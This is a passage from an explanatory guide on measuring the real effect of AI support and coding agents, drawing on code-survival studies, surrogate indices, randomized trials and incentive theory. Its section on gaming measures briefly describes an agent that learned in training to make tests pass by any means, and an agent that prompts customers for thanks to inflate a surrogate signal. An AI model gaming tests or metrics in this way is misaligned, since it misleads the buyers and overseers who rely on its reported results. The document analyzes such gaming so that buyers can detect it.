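Here $d_i$ is the number of failures at step $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of tickets that entered the step without a failure and that the store was still watching. $\hat{S}(t)$ estimates the share of tickets that have not failed by time $t$. With the two steps in this example,

$$\hat{S}(7) = \left(1 - \frac{60}{1000}\right)\left(1 - \frac{27}{540}\right) = 0.94 \times 0.95 = 0.893$$

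The estimated failure rate by day 7 is therefore 10.7%. A 72-hour rule captures only 6 of those percentage points, a little over half.

Another way to get a fair answer is to count only tickets closed at least a week ago, whether or not they reopened. Suppose 575 of the 1,000 tickets are that old, and 62 of them reopened within seven days. That gives 10.8%, almost the same answer, but it leaves out what the store knows about the other 425 tickets, including that 25 have already reopened.

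The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that the recent tickets will reopen at the same rate as the older ones did. This may be wrong if the provider released a new version of the agent last week. If 10% of the 400 recent tickets reopen between day 3 and day 7, instead of 5%, the true rate is 12.7%. The store should therefore make a separate estimate for each version. It also can't estimate the day-14 rate from these data, because it hasn't tracked any ticket for that long.

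### What happens to code after a merge

Researchers use the same methods to track code, treating a line of code like a ticket and a later change like a reopening. Early reports raised the concern that AI-written code might not last. The analytics company GitClear examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and found that developers were reverting or updating a growing share within two weeks. But GitClear couldn't tell which lines AI had written. As *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out, it compared the periods before and after the coding assistant Copilot appeared, so the increase might have had other causes.

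Later studies follow code known to come from agents, and many report a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly something happens in two groups. Suppose that on a given day developers change 1 in 1,000 of the human-written lines that nobody has touched yet. A hazard ratio of 0.8 for agent code means they change 0.8 in 1,000 of its untouched lines that day, and a ratio of 1.5 means 1.5 in 1,000. If the ratio stays constant, by the time developers have changed 25% of the human lines, they have changed about 21% of the agent lines at a ratio of 0.8 and 35% at a ratio of 1.5.

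Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines of code in 182 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). The hazard ratio for agent code compared with human code was 1.11, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.45, so there was no clear difference overall. In the raw percentages, agent code had survived more often, with 75.8% of its lines remaining compared with 65.6% of human lines. Censoring is one likely reason, because the agent lines were newer on average and developers had less time to change them.

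Xia and Miller did find a difference in why the code changed. Agent lines received bug fixes at a 49% higher rate than human lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merged pull requests within the same repositories and found that an agent's was about 1.6 times as likely as a human's to need a verified fix within 30 days.

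Two other studies are more favorable to agents. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that developers changed agent code later than human code when every pull request had the same weight (hazard ratio 0.83), but the difference was no longer statistically clear when every line had the same weight. Kraishan found that, over 90 days, developers changed code from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code less than human code, and code from Codex and Devin about as much as human code. But Popescu and colleagues, who followed code for three days to three weeks, found that human code was more likely to stay intact than code from any of the five agents they studied.

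### Why the studies disagree

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much of this disagreement comes from the choice of method. It analyzed 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories, and did so in 88 ways, which it calls specifications. Each specification combines choices such as how to follow a line when its file moves, whether to count each line or each pull request once, and whether to compare agent code with all human code or only with human code in the same repository. Half of the specifications cover Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which developers supervise to varying degrees. The other half cover Devin, an autonomous agent that developers give whole tasks.

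The supervised agents' code lasted longer than human code in 42 of 44 specifications (hazard ratio below 1), and the difference was statistically clear in 24. Most of the effect came from Copilot.

The result for Devin depended on whether the researchers treated every line of code as independent. When they did, 15 of the 22 specifications that compared Devin's code with human code from all repositories showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner. When they instead clustered the errors by repository, which accounts for lines in the same repository tending to change together, only 3 did.

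One commit in a project called lingo.dev restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. That was one decision, but a method that treats lines as independent counts it as 128 pieces of evidence. In one of the main analyses, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90. Treating the lines as independent gave an interval from 0.88 to 0.91, which seems to prove that Devin's code lasts longer. Clustering gave an interval from 0.43 to 1.89, so the true rate of change could be anywhere from less than half the human rate to almost double it. A store would make the same mistake if its payment system broke down one afternoon, 200 refund tickets reopened, and it counted them as 200 separate failures.

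Rahman and colleagues also shuffled the labels on the pull requests 500 times, so that any difference between "Devin" and "human" code was due to chance. The shuffled data often produced at least as many "sooner" results as the three they had found. When they compared code only within the same repository, they found no clear difference in any of the 22 specifications. But only 31 repositories contained both kinds of code, so this comparison could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's rate was less than about a third of the human rate or more than about three times it.

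The results for Devin also depend on whether the analysis gives equal weight to each line, each pull request or each block of neighboring lines. A single pull request, in a project called pdfme, contains 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and developers changed only 4.8% of those. With equal weight per line, this pull request dominates and the hazard ratio is 0.90. The ratio is 1.19 with equal weight per pull request and 1.56 with equal weight per block.

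A longer follow-up window changed the result for a similar reason. When the researchers required at least eight months of follow-up, Devin's hazard ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.70. This was mostly because the requirement removed every pull request from the last few months of the sample, including the one in pdfme, and with it 61.7% of Devin's lines. With the same pull requests removed but only five months of follow-up, the ratio was 1.72. Anyone who lengthens a window should therefore check which cases this removes before concluding that the work got worse with time.

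The length of the window may also help explain why Popescu and colleagues got less favorable results for agents. In Rahman and colleagues' data, developers had changed about 12% of Devin's lines, 11% of the supervised agents' lines and 10% of the human lines by 30 days after the merge. Over the whole period, though, they changed 21.5%, 20.1% and 25.0%, respectively. These differences are small and uncertain, but a study that stops after three weeks covers only the period in which agent code looks slightly worse.

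To find out why code changed, researchers have to classify thousands of commits, and the method they use can also determine the result. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues found that a simple search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matched "Co-authored-by", a note that agents add to their commits. This made agent code appear to need far more preventive work. In the later study, keyword rules agreed with human labels at a kappa of only 0.38, while three language models reached about 0.7, roughly the same as the agreement between two people.

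Rahman and colleagues then applied approximate versions of five published designs to their own data:

| Study | What it counted | What it reported | Result on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Changes to lines, over about a year | No clear difference overall, but more corrective changes to agent code | No clear difference overall; the direction of the corrective result depends on the classifier |
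| Popescu and colleagues | Commits whose added lines all stay intact, up to three weeks | Human code stays intact more often than any agent's | Agrees for Claude Code and Devin, but not for Codex and Copilot |
| Kraishan | Later commits to the most-changed file, over 90 days | Less change to code from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code | Agrees for Copilot; no agent clearly differs after allowing for differences between projects |
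| Sawada and colleagues | Later commits to files that agents created, over six months | People do about 83% of the maintenance | People do 88% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Verified fixes, within 30 days | Agent merges need more fixes | Not comparable, because the data record all changes and not verified fixes |

The hazard ratio for Xia and Miller's corrective result was 0.68 with keyword rules and 1.37 with language models, and neither was statistically significant. This doesn't refute their finding, because their own classifier, which combined rules with a language model, agreed very closely with human labels on a sample of 100 commits. But the finding needs to be confirmed with a second classifier before a buyer relies on it.

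The last two rows of the table also seem to conflict on who repairs agents' code, but both can be true. People do most of the later work on agent code, which includes new features and tidying. An agent may still make most of the quick repairs to its own changes, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of verified fixes came from the agent that wrote the original change.

### A checklist for studies of merged code

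Rahman and colleagues turned their results into ten recommendations, which a buyer can also use to judge a provider's claim that its code lasts:

1. Follow each line through moves and renames, and check that every recorded change really happened. (A method that went by line number was right about only 36% of the changes it reported.)
2. Leave out generated files and code copied from elsewhere. Give results per line and per pull request, and say how much of the code comes from the largest pull requests.
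3. Separate real edits from deletions and changes in spacing.
4. Test the method of classifying changes against human labels, and correct for its errors.
5. Compare agent code with human code in the same repository. State how many repositories contain both, and how small a difference the study could detect.
6. Cluster the errors by repository, and compare the results with shuffled labels.
7. State the follow-up window and which work it leaves out, then try a longer one.
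8. Say who counts as the person or agent that made a change, and report separately how often agents changed their own code.
9. Check whether the hazard ratio changes over time. If a pattern appears only in a window chosen after seeing the data, test it on other repositories.
10. Publish the results of every reasonable combination of choices.

Items 2, 5, 6 and 7 mattered most for how long the code seemed to last. Item 5 is especially useful to a buyer, because averages across projects may not apply to the buyer's own project. In the project weave, developers changed 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of those written by humans. In mini-qr, they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the humans' lines, although the agents had written only 30 lines there.

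### Does lasting code mean good code?

How long code lasts is a doubtful measure of quality, even if measured perfectly. Bad code may stay because nobody uses it or understands it well enough to change it, and good code may change often because customers like the feature and ask for more.

The pricing rule shows how badly the measure can mislead. A study of surviving lines would record the three copies the developer updated as changed and the forgotten one in the refund calculator as intact, even though the forgotten copy caused the wrong refunds.

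After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that only about one in four commits that changed the code fixed a defect. The estimate was almost the same for agent and human code. Nearly a fifth of all line edits changed only the spacing. Some early changes continue the original job. Half of Devin's changes to its own code came within about three days of the merge, and in a sample of 20 of these changes, 14 belonged to the same piece of work or series of tasks.

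Counting only verified fixes is better because it leaves out new features and restyling, but it misses faults that nobody has noticed. A project with few users will record few fixes, however bad its code is. The store's accountant found the wrong refunds only by checking the books. Without that check, no fix to the agent's change would have been recorded.

Security scanners can find some faults that nobody has noticed. Xia and Miller ran one on every commit and found 1.51 times as many serious warnings per line in agent code as in human code. Scanners raise false alarms and detect only the weaknesses their rules describe, but their results don't depend on how many people use the software. A buyer can therefore combine three figures: warnings at delivery, faults traced to the change during the follow-up window, and how often people used or altered the code during that time. The third figure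 matters because finding no faults is stronger evidence when the code has been used or changed often.

### Deciding before the result is in

The store judges success after 30 days, but it may have to choose between its current agent and a new version this week. In that case, it needs a surrogate, an early measurement it can use to estimate the later outcome under stated assumptions.

The simplest surrogate is the same measurement taken earlier. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), an account of industry practice, calls this an autosurrogate. Suppose 30-day failures have usually been 1.4 times as common as 7-day failures. If the new version cuts 7-day failures by 2 percentage points, the store predicts a cut of 2.8 points at 30 days. This works only if failures keep arriving at the same pace. If the new version tells customers to allow ten days for a refund instead of five, complaints that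 used to arrive on day six will arrive on day eleven, and the 7-day rate will fall even if just as many refunds go wrong.

The store can also use a different early signal. Suppose its records show that a problem stays solved for 30 days in 95% of cases when the customer confirms on the same day that the answer helped, and in 80% of cases when the customer doesn't. With the present agent, 40% of customers confirm. With the new one, 60% do. The predicted success rates are

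$$\text{present agent: } 0.40 \times 95\% + 0.60 \times 80\% = 86\%$$

$$\text{new agent: } 0.60 \times 95\% + 0.40 \times 80\% = 89\%$$

The store therefore expects the new agent to raise 30-day success by 3 points, and it can make this prediction on the first day.

The surrogate index, which the researchers Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed, does the same calculation with many early signals at once. It starts with past cases for which the late outcome is known. From these, the store estimates $\mu(S, X)$, the average outcome $Y$ for cases with early signals $S$ and starting characteristics $X$, such as the type of problem and the size of the order. It then applies this estimate to the early signals of the new cases. In a simplified form of the equation in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), the expected outcome under agent $a$ is

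$$E[Y(a)] = E\big[\,E[\mu(S, X) \mid A = a,\, X]\,\big]$$

where $A$ is the agent that handled the case. The inner average covers the early signals that agent $a$ produces for each type of case, and the outer one covers the mix of cases.

The method depends on three assumptions:

- Cases with the same starting characteristics are equally likely to do well, whichever agent they go to (unconfoundedness). The store can't give the easy tickets to the new agent.
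- Once the store knows the early signals and starting characteristics, knowing which agent did the work tells it nothing more about the late outcome (surrogacy). The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this condition in 1989.
- The link between early signals and late outcomes is the same in the past cases as in the new ones (comparability). It could change if the store switched to a slower bank.

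### How an early signal can mislead

Prentice's criterion is hard to meet. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), it can fail in two ways even if the store assigns tickets at random.

An early signal can mislead when the agent affects the late outcome without affecting the signal. For example, an agent that stops checking which card will receive a payment may get just as many thanks on the first day but more complaints on the sixth.

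The other is that something the store hasn't recorded affects both the signal and the outcome. Customers with simple problems may be more likely to confirm and also less likely to come back. In that case, confirmation identifies easy cases, and getting more customers to confirm won't make the hard cases easier.

Suppose the new agent merely ends each conversation with "If this helped, please say thanks!" and otherwise works exactly like the old one:

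| Customers | Share | Solved after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Would have confirmed anyway | 40% | 95% |
| Confirm only because the agent asked | 20% | 80% |
| Don't confirm | 40% | 80% |

Confirmations rise to 60%, and the store predicts a success rate of 89%. The true rate is still 86%, because no customer's outcome changed. Only 90% of customers who confirm now have a lasting solution, down from 95%. This violates Prentice's criterion, because the likelihood that a customer who confirms has a lasting solution depends on which agent received the confirmation.

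The true result can even get worse while the signal improves, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. If the new agent also skips the card check, success might fall to 85% among customers who confirm and 75% among the rest. The overall rate would then fall from 86% to 81%, although more customers said thanks.

Surrogates save a lot of time and data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in 30-day success from 86% to 89%, the store would need about 1,900 tickets for each agent and a month's wait. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in confirmations from 40% to 60%, it would need only about 95 tickets for each agent and would have the result the same day. But that result wouldn't show whether confirmations still predict 30-day success as well as they used to.

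A signal closer to the result is harder to raise without solving the problem. For a refund, the store could check on day two whether the bank accepted the payment. Several signals are usually better than one because they are more likely to capture the different ways an agent can affect the outcome. The bank's acceptance, a confirmed card number and no second message would together be a much better surrogate than a thank-you.

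The store can test a surrogate by waiting for the real outcome and comparing the two. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this for a subscription business, using revenue over 18 months as the late outcome. After the first month, estimates from the surrogate index were statistically indistinguishable from those based on the real outcome. Using early revenue alone to choose which subscribers to target did not detectably beat the company's existing approach. The long-term figures depended on a fairly small number of subscribers, so these comparisons are imprecise. A successful test applies only to changes like the ones it covered. For example, a surrogate that worked for three earlier versions of an agent may fail for a fourth that has learned to ask for thanks.

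For code, good surrogates are harder to find. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merged pull requests that later needed a fix with those that didn't, using signals available at the time of the merge. Overall, the two groups looked almost the same. Within a repository, though, a pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. *Will It Survive?* found that the size and recent history of a file were better than the code itself at predicting whether developers would change it again. Features such as the file's age and recent changes were only slightly better than chance at predicting when they would change it. These signals can help a buyer decide which changes to watch, but they are poor evidence of how well the agent did the job, because they mostly describe how difficult the job was and which part of the program it touched.

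## Separating the AI's effect from what would have happened anyway

Even an accurate 30-day success rate doesn't show what an agent contributed. Without the agent, some customers would have found the answer on a help page or stopped asking, and many stores send the agent easy tickets. To measure that contribution, a buyer needs a comparison group of similar customers who write in during the same period but don't get the agent.

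Suppose an agent receives 10,000 conversations and the provider bills 6,500 of them as solved, at $0.99 each. The store sends another 10,000, chosen at random, to its old system, a help page followed by a queue for a support worker. Of these customers, 2,000 never reach a worker, because they find the answer themselves or leave. The agent therefore produced only 4,500 additional resolutions:

$$\text{cost per additional resolution} = \frac{6{,}500 \times \$0.99}{6{,}500 - 2{,}000} = \$1.43$$

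With groups this large, chance alone would move the figure by only about four cents either way.

A "resolution" here means only that the conversation ended without a support worker. Suppose the store contacts customers in both groups and finds that the customer had given up in 2,000 of the agent's 6,500 resolutions and in 800 of the comparison group's 2,000. The agent then solved 4,500 problems and the old system 1,200, so each additional solved problem costs $1.95. The agent's group also had 1,200 more customers who gave up. The store has to check both groups in the same way. If it checked only the agent's customers, it would count all 2,000 of the comparison group's resolutions as solved problems and calculate a cost of $2.57.

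The other 8,000 customers in the comparison group reached support workers, who probably solved most of their problems. The store is therefore paying mainly to save workers' time. That is a good deal if the agent costs less than the time it saves and if customers fare about as well as they would have with a person.

Comparing the agent's success rate with the workers' doesn't settle that second condition, because the two may handle different tickets. In this invented example, the agent gets most of the easy ones:

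| Tickets solved | Agent | Support workers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 765 of 900 (85%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Hard | 40 of 100 (40%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| All | 805 of 1,000 (80.5%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) |

The agent does worse on both kinds of ticket and still looks far better overall.

Published evaluations rarely measure what an agent changes in practice. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers from 2023 to early 2025 and found that 83% included technical measures such as accuracy, 30% included economic measures, and 5% included any measurement over time.

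### A randomized experiment at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with support workers on the same kinds of problem. Alibaba ran the experiment on its shopping site Taobao in August 2024, covering 680,676 chats. It used employee numbers to randomly assign 302 support workers to work with the agent and 345 to work without it.

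The agent handled only chats about standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the total. Workers in the first group supervised the agent on these "eligible" chats and handled all others themselves. Workers in the second group handled all their chats themselves, so the researchers could compare eligible chats between the two groups.

The researchers measured how long each chat lasted, whether the customer made contact again within seven days (43% did), and the customer's rating from 1 to 5, which 17% of chats received. During the first 14 days of the month, nobody had the agent. The researchers calculated how much each group's results changed between those 14 days and the next 17, then subtracted the second group's change from the first's. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed both groups' results equally, such as a sale.

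| Effect of the agent | Eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 15.5% shorter | 1.8% shorter | 3.1% shorter |
| Repeat contacts | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |
| Rating | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06 (not significant) |

(Wang and colleagues analyzed the logarithm of duration and read the results directly as percentages, which gives 16.8% for eligible chats. The durations here are converted, because the two diverge for large changes.)

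Customers with eligible chats got faster answers but liked them less. It's uncertain whether the answers also solved fewer problems. Repeat contacts changed little, but the experiment doesn't rule out a modest increase. The 95% interval for the change runs from about 0.6 points lower to 5.2 points higher, and when the researchers analyzed the data by hour instead of by day, a rise of 2.5 points was statistically significant.

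The agent also affected chats it never handled. Workers with access to the agent switched away from their other customers less often, finished those chats slightly faster and got better ratings for them. These chats were 94% of the total, so a small improvement in them offset the large drop on eligible chats.

This spillover is a good reason to assign whole workers to a group. If some of each worker's chats had gone to the agent, the extra attention would have raised the ratings of the rest and made the agent look worse than it was.

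### Results by type of escalation

The agent finished only about a third of its chats alone. In the rest, a support worker took over, either because monitoring software raised an alarm or because the worker decided to step in. To study these cases separately, Wang and colleagues paired 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar chats handled by workers without the agent. They matched on factors including the type of problem, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's earlier results.

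| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software flagged a problem the agent couldn't handle | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| The worker chose to step in | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

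Support workers could rescue a chat when the AI agent had reached the limit of its abilities, though the chat took longer than if a person had handled it throughout. They did much worse when the customer was already frustrated. In those chats, they sent fewer messages after taking over and were less likely to take the initiative. Wang and colleagues think these handovers came so late that the workers saw little chance of recovery, and that earlier handovers would help.

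That is plausible, but Alibaba assigned workers at random, not types of escalation. The last row contains chats selected because the customer became frustrated. They were matched with chats that started out similar, but many of the customers in those chats probably stayed calm, so some of the difference would appear even if the agent had done nothing wrong. In the first row, the selection should favor the agent, because these chats went smoothly enough that nobody intervened, yet ratings still fell by 0.86. Repeat contacts didn't rise, so Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated, not the solutions it offered. A buyer would need both measures to see this pattern.

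Alibaba developed this agent in May 2024. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to how a current agent would perform. The experiment ended after 17 days, and every worker got the agent the next day, which left no comparison group for measuring longer-term effects.

A store can avoid that by permanently sending a small random share of customers to human support workers. A larger share gives an answer sooner. Suppose the store has 10,000 conversations a month, about 43% lead to a repeat contact, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of two percentage points. It would need about ten months if it sent 5% of customers to workers, and about three months if it sent 20%.

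### Comparing a new agent with an old one

Gupta and colleagues report more recent randomized comparisons for five agents at Nubank. They measured satisfaction right after the conversation, with a score based on how likely customers are to recommend the company. The self-service rate is the share of requests resolved without a support worker.

| Agent's subject | Change in satisfaction (points) | Change in self-service rate (points) | Satisfaction compared with human experts (points) |
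|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

Satisfaction rose for all five agents, and the self-service rate, the share of customers who managed without a support worker, rose for four. Gupta and colleagues attribute the one decline to temporary failures in requests to the language model. The other four agents probably didn't raise satisfaction just by handing more hard cases to support workers, because that would have lowered their self-service rates. The two measures still changed by very different amounts. Customers were far more satisfied with the debt agent than with its predecessor, but its self-service rate was barely higher.

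These are gains over earlier agents or the bank's previous system. The first card-delivery agent could only search help articles or transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could look up the parcel and order a new card. The 29-point rise shows what these improvements added, so a buyer can't use it to estimate what the agent adds over having no AI.

The last column isn't a randomized comparison. Human experts receive the customers the agent passes to them, who probably have harder problems. With the same mix of customers, the experts' lead might be larger.

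Picking the best of several versions also exaggerates the measured gain. Nubank tried ten versions of the card-delivery agent against the old system. If ten versions were equally good and each result had a standard error of 3 points, the top one would look about 4.6 points better than it was. That hardly matters for a gain of 37 points, but it could account for all of a 4.5-point gain. Retesting the best version on new customers removes the exaggeration.

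### More code, but not much more software

In software, the measured effect of AI depends heavily on what the buyer counts. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

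Some of that increase may have happened without AI. Developers started using it at different times, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use seen in April 2026. Roughly 12% came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use. The gradual part is less certain, because productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code.

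The estimate depends on the method. When He and colleagues treated adoption as a single step, output rose by 42%. Allowing for monthly changes that affected everyone cut this to 22%. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI gave 14% and 18%, and neither result was significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these last two are too low because they attribute much of the growth in early 2026 to monthly changes rather than to AI. The study is good evidence that AI raised output at this company, but not of exactly how much.

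The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the extra pull requests weren't just old ones cut into pieces. Quality is harder to judge. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it slipped from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, but the total grew so much that the number of these per developer rose to about 1.4 times its earlier level.

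Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Merging a change in 2026 therefore required less human scrutiny than a year earlier, so a steady merge rate is weak evidence of steady quality. The figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they wouldn't show whether code is slowly becoming harder to change.

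They also don't show whether the company's customers got better software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to answering that, with data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Tools that complete code as a developer types raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects these developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by only 30%.

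Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which every stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review. If the previous stage produces $A$ times as much and human effort stays the same, the stage's own output is multiplied by

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is roughly the percentage by which output rises when the previous stage supplies 1% more, and $\sigma$ describes how easily that extra supply can replace human effort. The researchers estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. If $\theta$ is 0.5, doubling the supply of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%, because people still have to review and assemble the code. The researchers chose $\sigma$ to fit the pattern they had found,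 so the model offers an explanation of the pattern but is not separate evidence for it.

The study also covers four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps grew overall, though by very different amounts across the marketplaces. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't grow in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them. The marketplace figures are trends with no comparison group, so they can't show what use would have been without AI. The study leaves out software that companies build for internal use, which is what many buyers of coding agents want.

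### When random assignment isn't possible

A store may be unable to assign customers at random because its software can't split a queue, or because managers want everyone to have the agent. It can often still introduce the agent in stages. Suppose the returns queue gets it in March and the delivery queue has to wait until June. Between February and April, repeat contacts fall from 20% to 16% in the returns queue and from 22% to 21% in the delivery queue. The estimated effect is

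$$(16 - 20) - (21 - 22) = -3 \text{ percentage points}$$

This method assumes that both queues would have changed by the same amount without the agent. The store can check whether they moved together in the months before March, but even if they did, they might not have continued to. If the store also hired three experienced workers for the returns queue in March, the method can't separate their effect from the agent's.

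The store should draw lots to decide the order in which queues get the agent, because a provider that chooses where to start might pick the queue that is about to improve. In He and colleagues' study, developers who adopted AI early were already far more productive than the rest. When the delivery queue gets the agent in June, the store should compare it with a queue that doesn't have the agent yet. The returns queue already has it and may still be improving as the store refines the agent's instructions, so subtracting that improvement would hide part of the agent's effect on the delivery queue.

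If the agent is already in use everywhere, the store can match each of its tickets with a similar one from before the rollout. Demirer and colleagues did something like this, pairing each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. They chose developers from the earlier year because many present-day developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. But anything else that changed during the year can look like an effect of AI. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to coding tools that don't use AI. The store could test whether its matched customers differ in something the agent can't have affected, such as how often they had complained the year before.

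The store should match tickets using only what it knew before the agent replied, such as the type of problem, the size of the order and the wording of the first message. Matching on the length of the conversation would remove part of the effect the store wants to measure. The store should also report how many tickets had no good match, since the result doesn't apply to them. Wang and colleagues matched 96% of the agent's chats. Even a close match can't account for differences that nobody recorded.

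Comparing work within the same project or queue removes the effect of differences between projects. At the company studied by He et al., AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older ones wasn't statistically significant. If one team used AI on new code and another worked without it on old code, comparing the teams would mix the effect of the AI with the effect of the code's age.

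Within a queue, though, the agent and the support workers affect each other's results. If the agent takes the easy tickets, the workers' success rate falls even though they work as well as before, and the agent appears to outperform them. So the store should also track the outcome of every ticket in the queue, whoever handled it. In the earlier example, the agent and the workers together solved 1,385 of 2,000 tickets, while the workers alone would have solved 1,440 at their usual success rates.

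## Keeping the measure from being gamed

Tracking every ticket in the queue gives a fair picture only if nobody is manipulating the numbers. Once money, a target or an agent's training depends on a measure, someone has a reason to manipulate it.

An agent that was rewarded in training for passing tests may have learned to do whatever makes them pass, and an instruction such as "get all the tests green" encourages this further. The provider can influence the result by writing the measure's definition, as with Fin's treatment of silent customers. Support workers with a monthly target can meet it by closing a difficult ticket on the 31st and opening a new one on the 1st.

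The buyer, by contrast, saves money when fewer tickets count as solved. If it paid nothing whenever a support worker joined a conversation, it could avoid charges by having a worker add a friendly line to every solved ticket. Intercom prevents this by letting only a customer's request for help cancel the charge.

### When the buyer can measure only part of the job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a job with several parts, only some of which the buyer can measure. It begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills tested. In the model, pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

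Suppose a developer has 10 hours to divide between passing tests ($t$) and sound design ($a$), and the value of the work is

$$\text{value} = \sqrt{t \times a}$$

If the store pays only for passed tests, the developer spends all 10 hours on passing tests, so $a$ and the value are both 0. If the store pays a flat fee and asks for an even split of the hours, the value is √(5 × 5) = 5.

In this invented example, the developer works 10 hours under either kind of pay, spends no time on design when paid only for tests, and follows the store's wishes when the fee is flat. Code with no design work is worth nothing. If these assumptions are too strong, the gap in value between the two kinds of pay shrinks. A developer who is paid only for tests but spends one hour on design out of pride produces a value of √(9 × 1) = 3. A developer on a flat fee who stops after six hours, with three on each part,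 produces the same value. Flat pay is therefore better only if people still work reasonably hard without a bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive how large the reward for the measured part should be. In a simplified form that leaves out risk,

$$\text{best reward per hour on tests} = v_t - k\,v_a$$

Here $v_t$ is the value of an extra hour on tests, $v_a$ is the value of an extra hour on design, and $k$ is the number of design hours lost for each extra hour on tests. If $v_t$ is $60, $v_a$ is $80 and $k$ is one half, the best reward is $20. If $k$ is 1, the formula gives −$20, so the store shouldn't reward tests. But if work on the tests makes good design easier, $k$ is negative and the reward should be more than $60.

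Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common. Homeowners can measure the date but not the builder's care. Commercial buyers, who can specify and monitor quality better, often include such terms. The paper also mentions another possible explanation, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, and that would cancel any deadline.

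An AI agent earns no wages, so the provider usually fits the worker's role in this model better. The provider's engineers decide whether to spend next month raising the billed resolution rate or fixing mistakes that appear after billing. Training can create the same imbalance in the agent, because it reinforces whatever behavior scores well.

The economist George Baker's work suggests why a buyer can't avoid the problem just by choosing a measure that has always tracked value closely. In his model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, an imperfect proxy leads workers to put their effort in the wrong places, so the best incentives are weaker than in standard theory.

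For example, suppose that over four weeks an agent closes 500, 600, 700 and 800 tickets and solves 400, 480, 560 and 640 of them. The two numbers correlate perfectly because busy weeks raise both. The provider then has time to make one change. Confirming customers' card numbers would add 20 closed tickets a week, all of them solved. Closing conversations sooner when customers stop replying would add 50 closed tickets a week and solve nothing. At $0.99 per closed ticket, the provider would earn an extra $19.80 a week from confirming card numbers and $49.50 from closing conversations sooner.

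### Reporting on the best possible day

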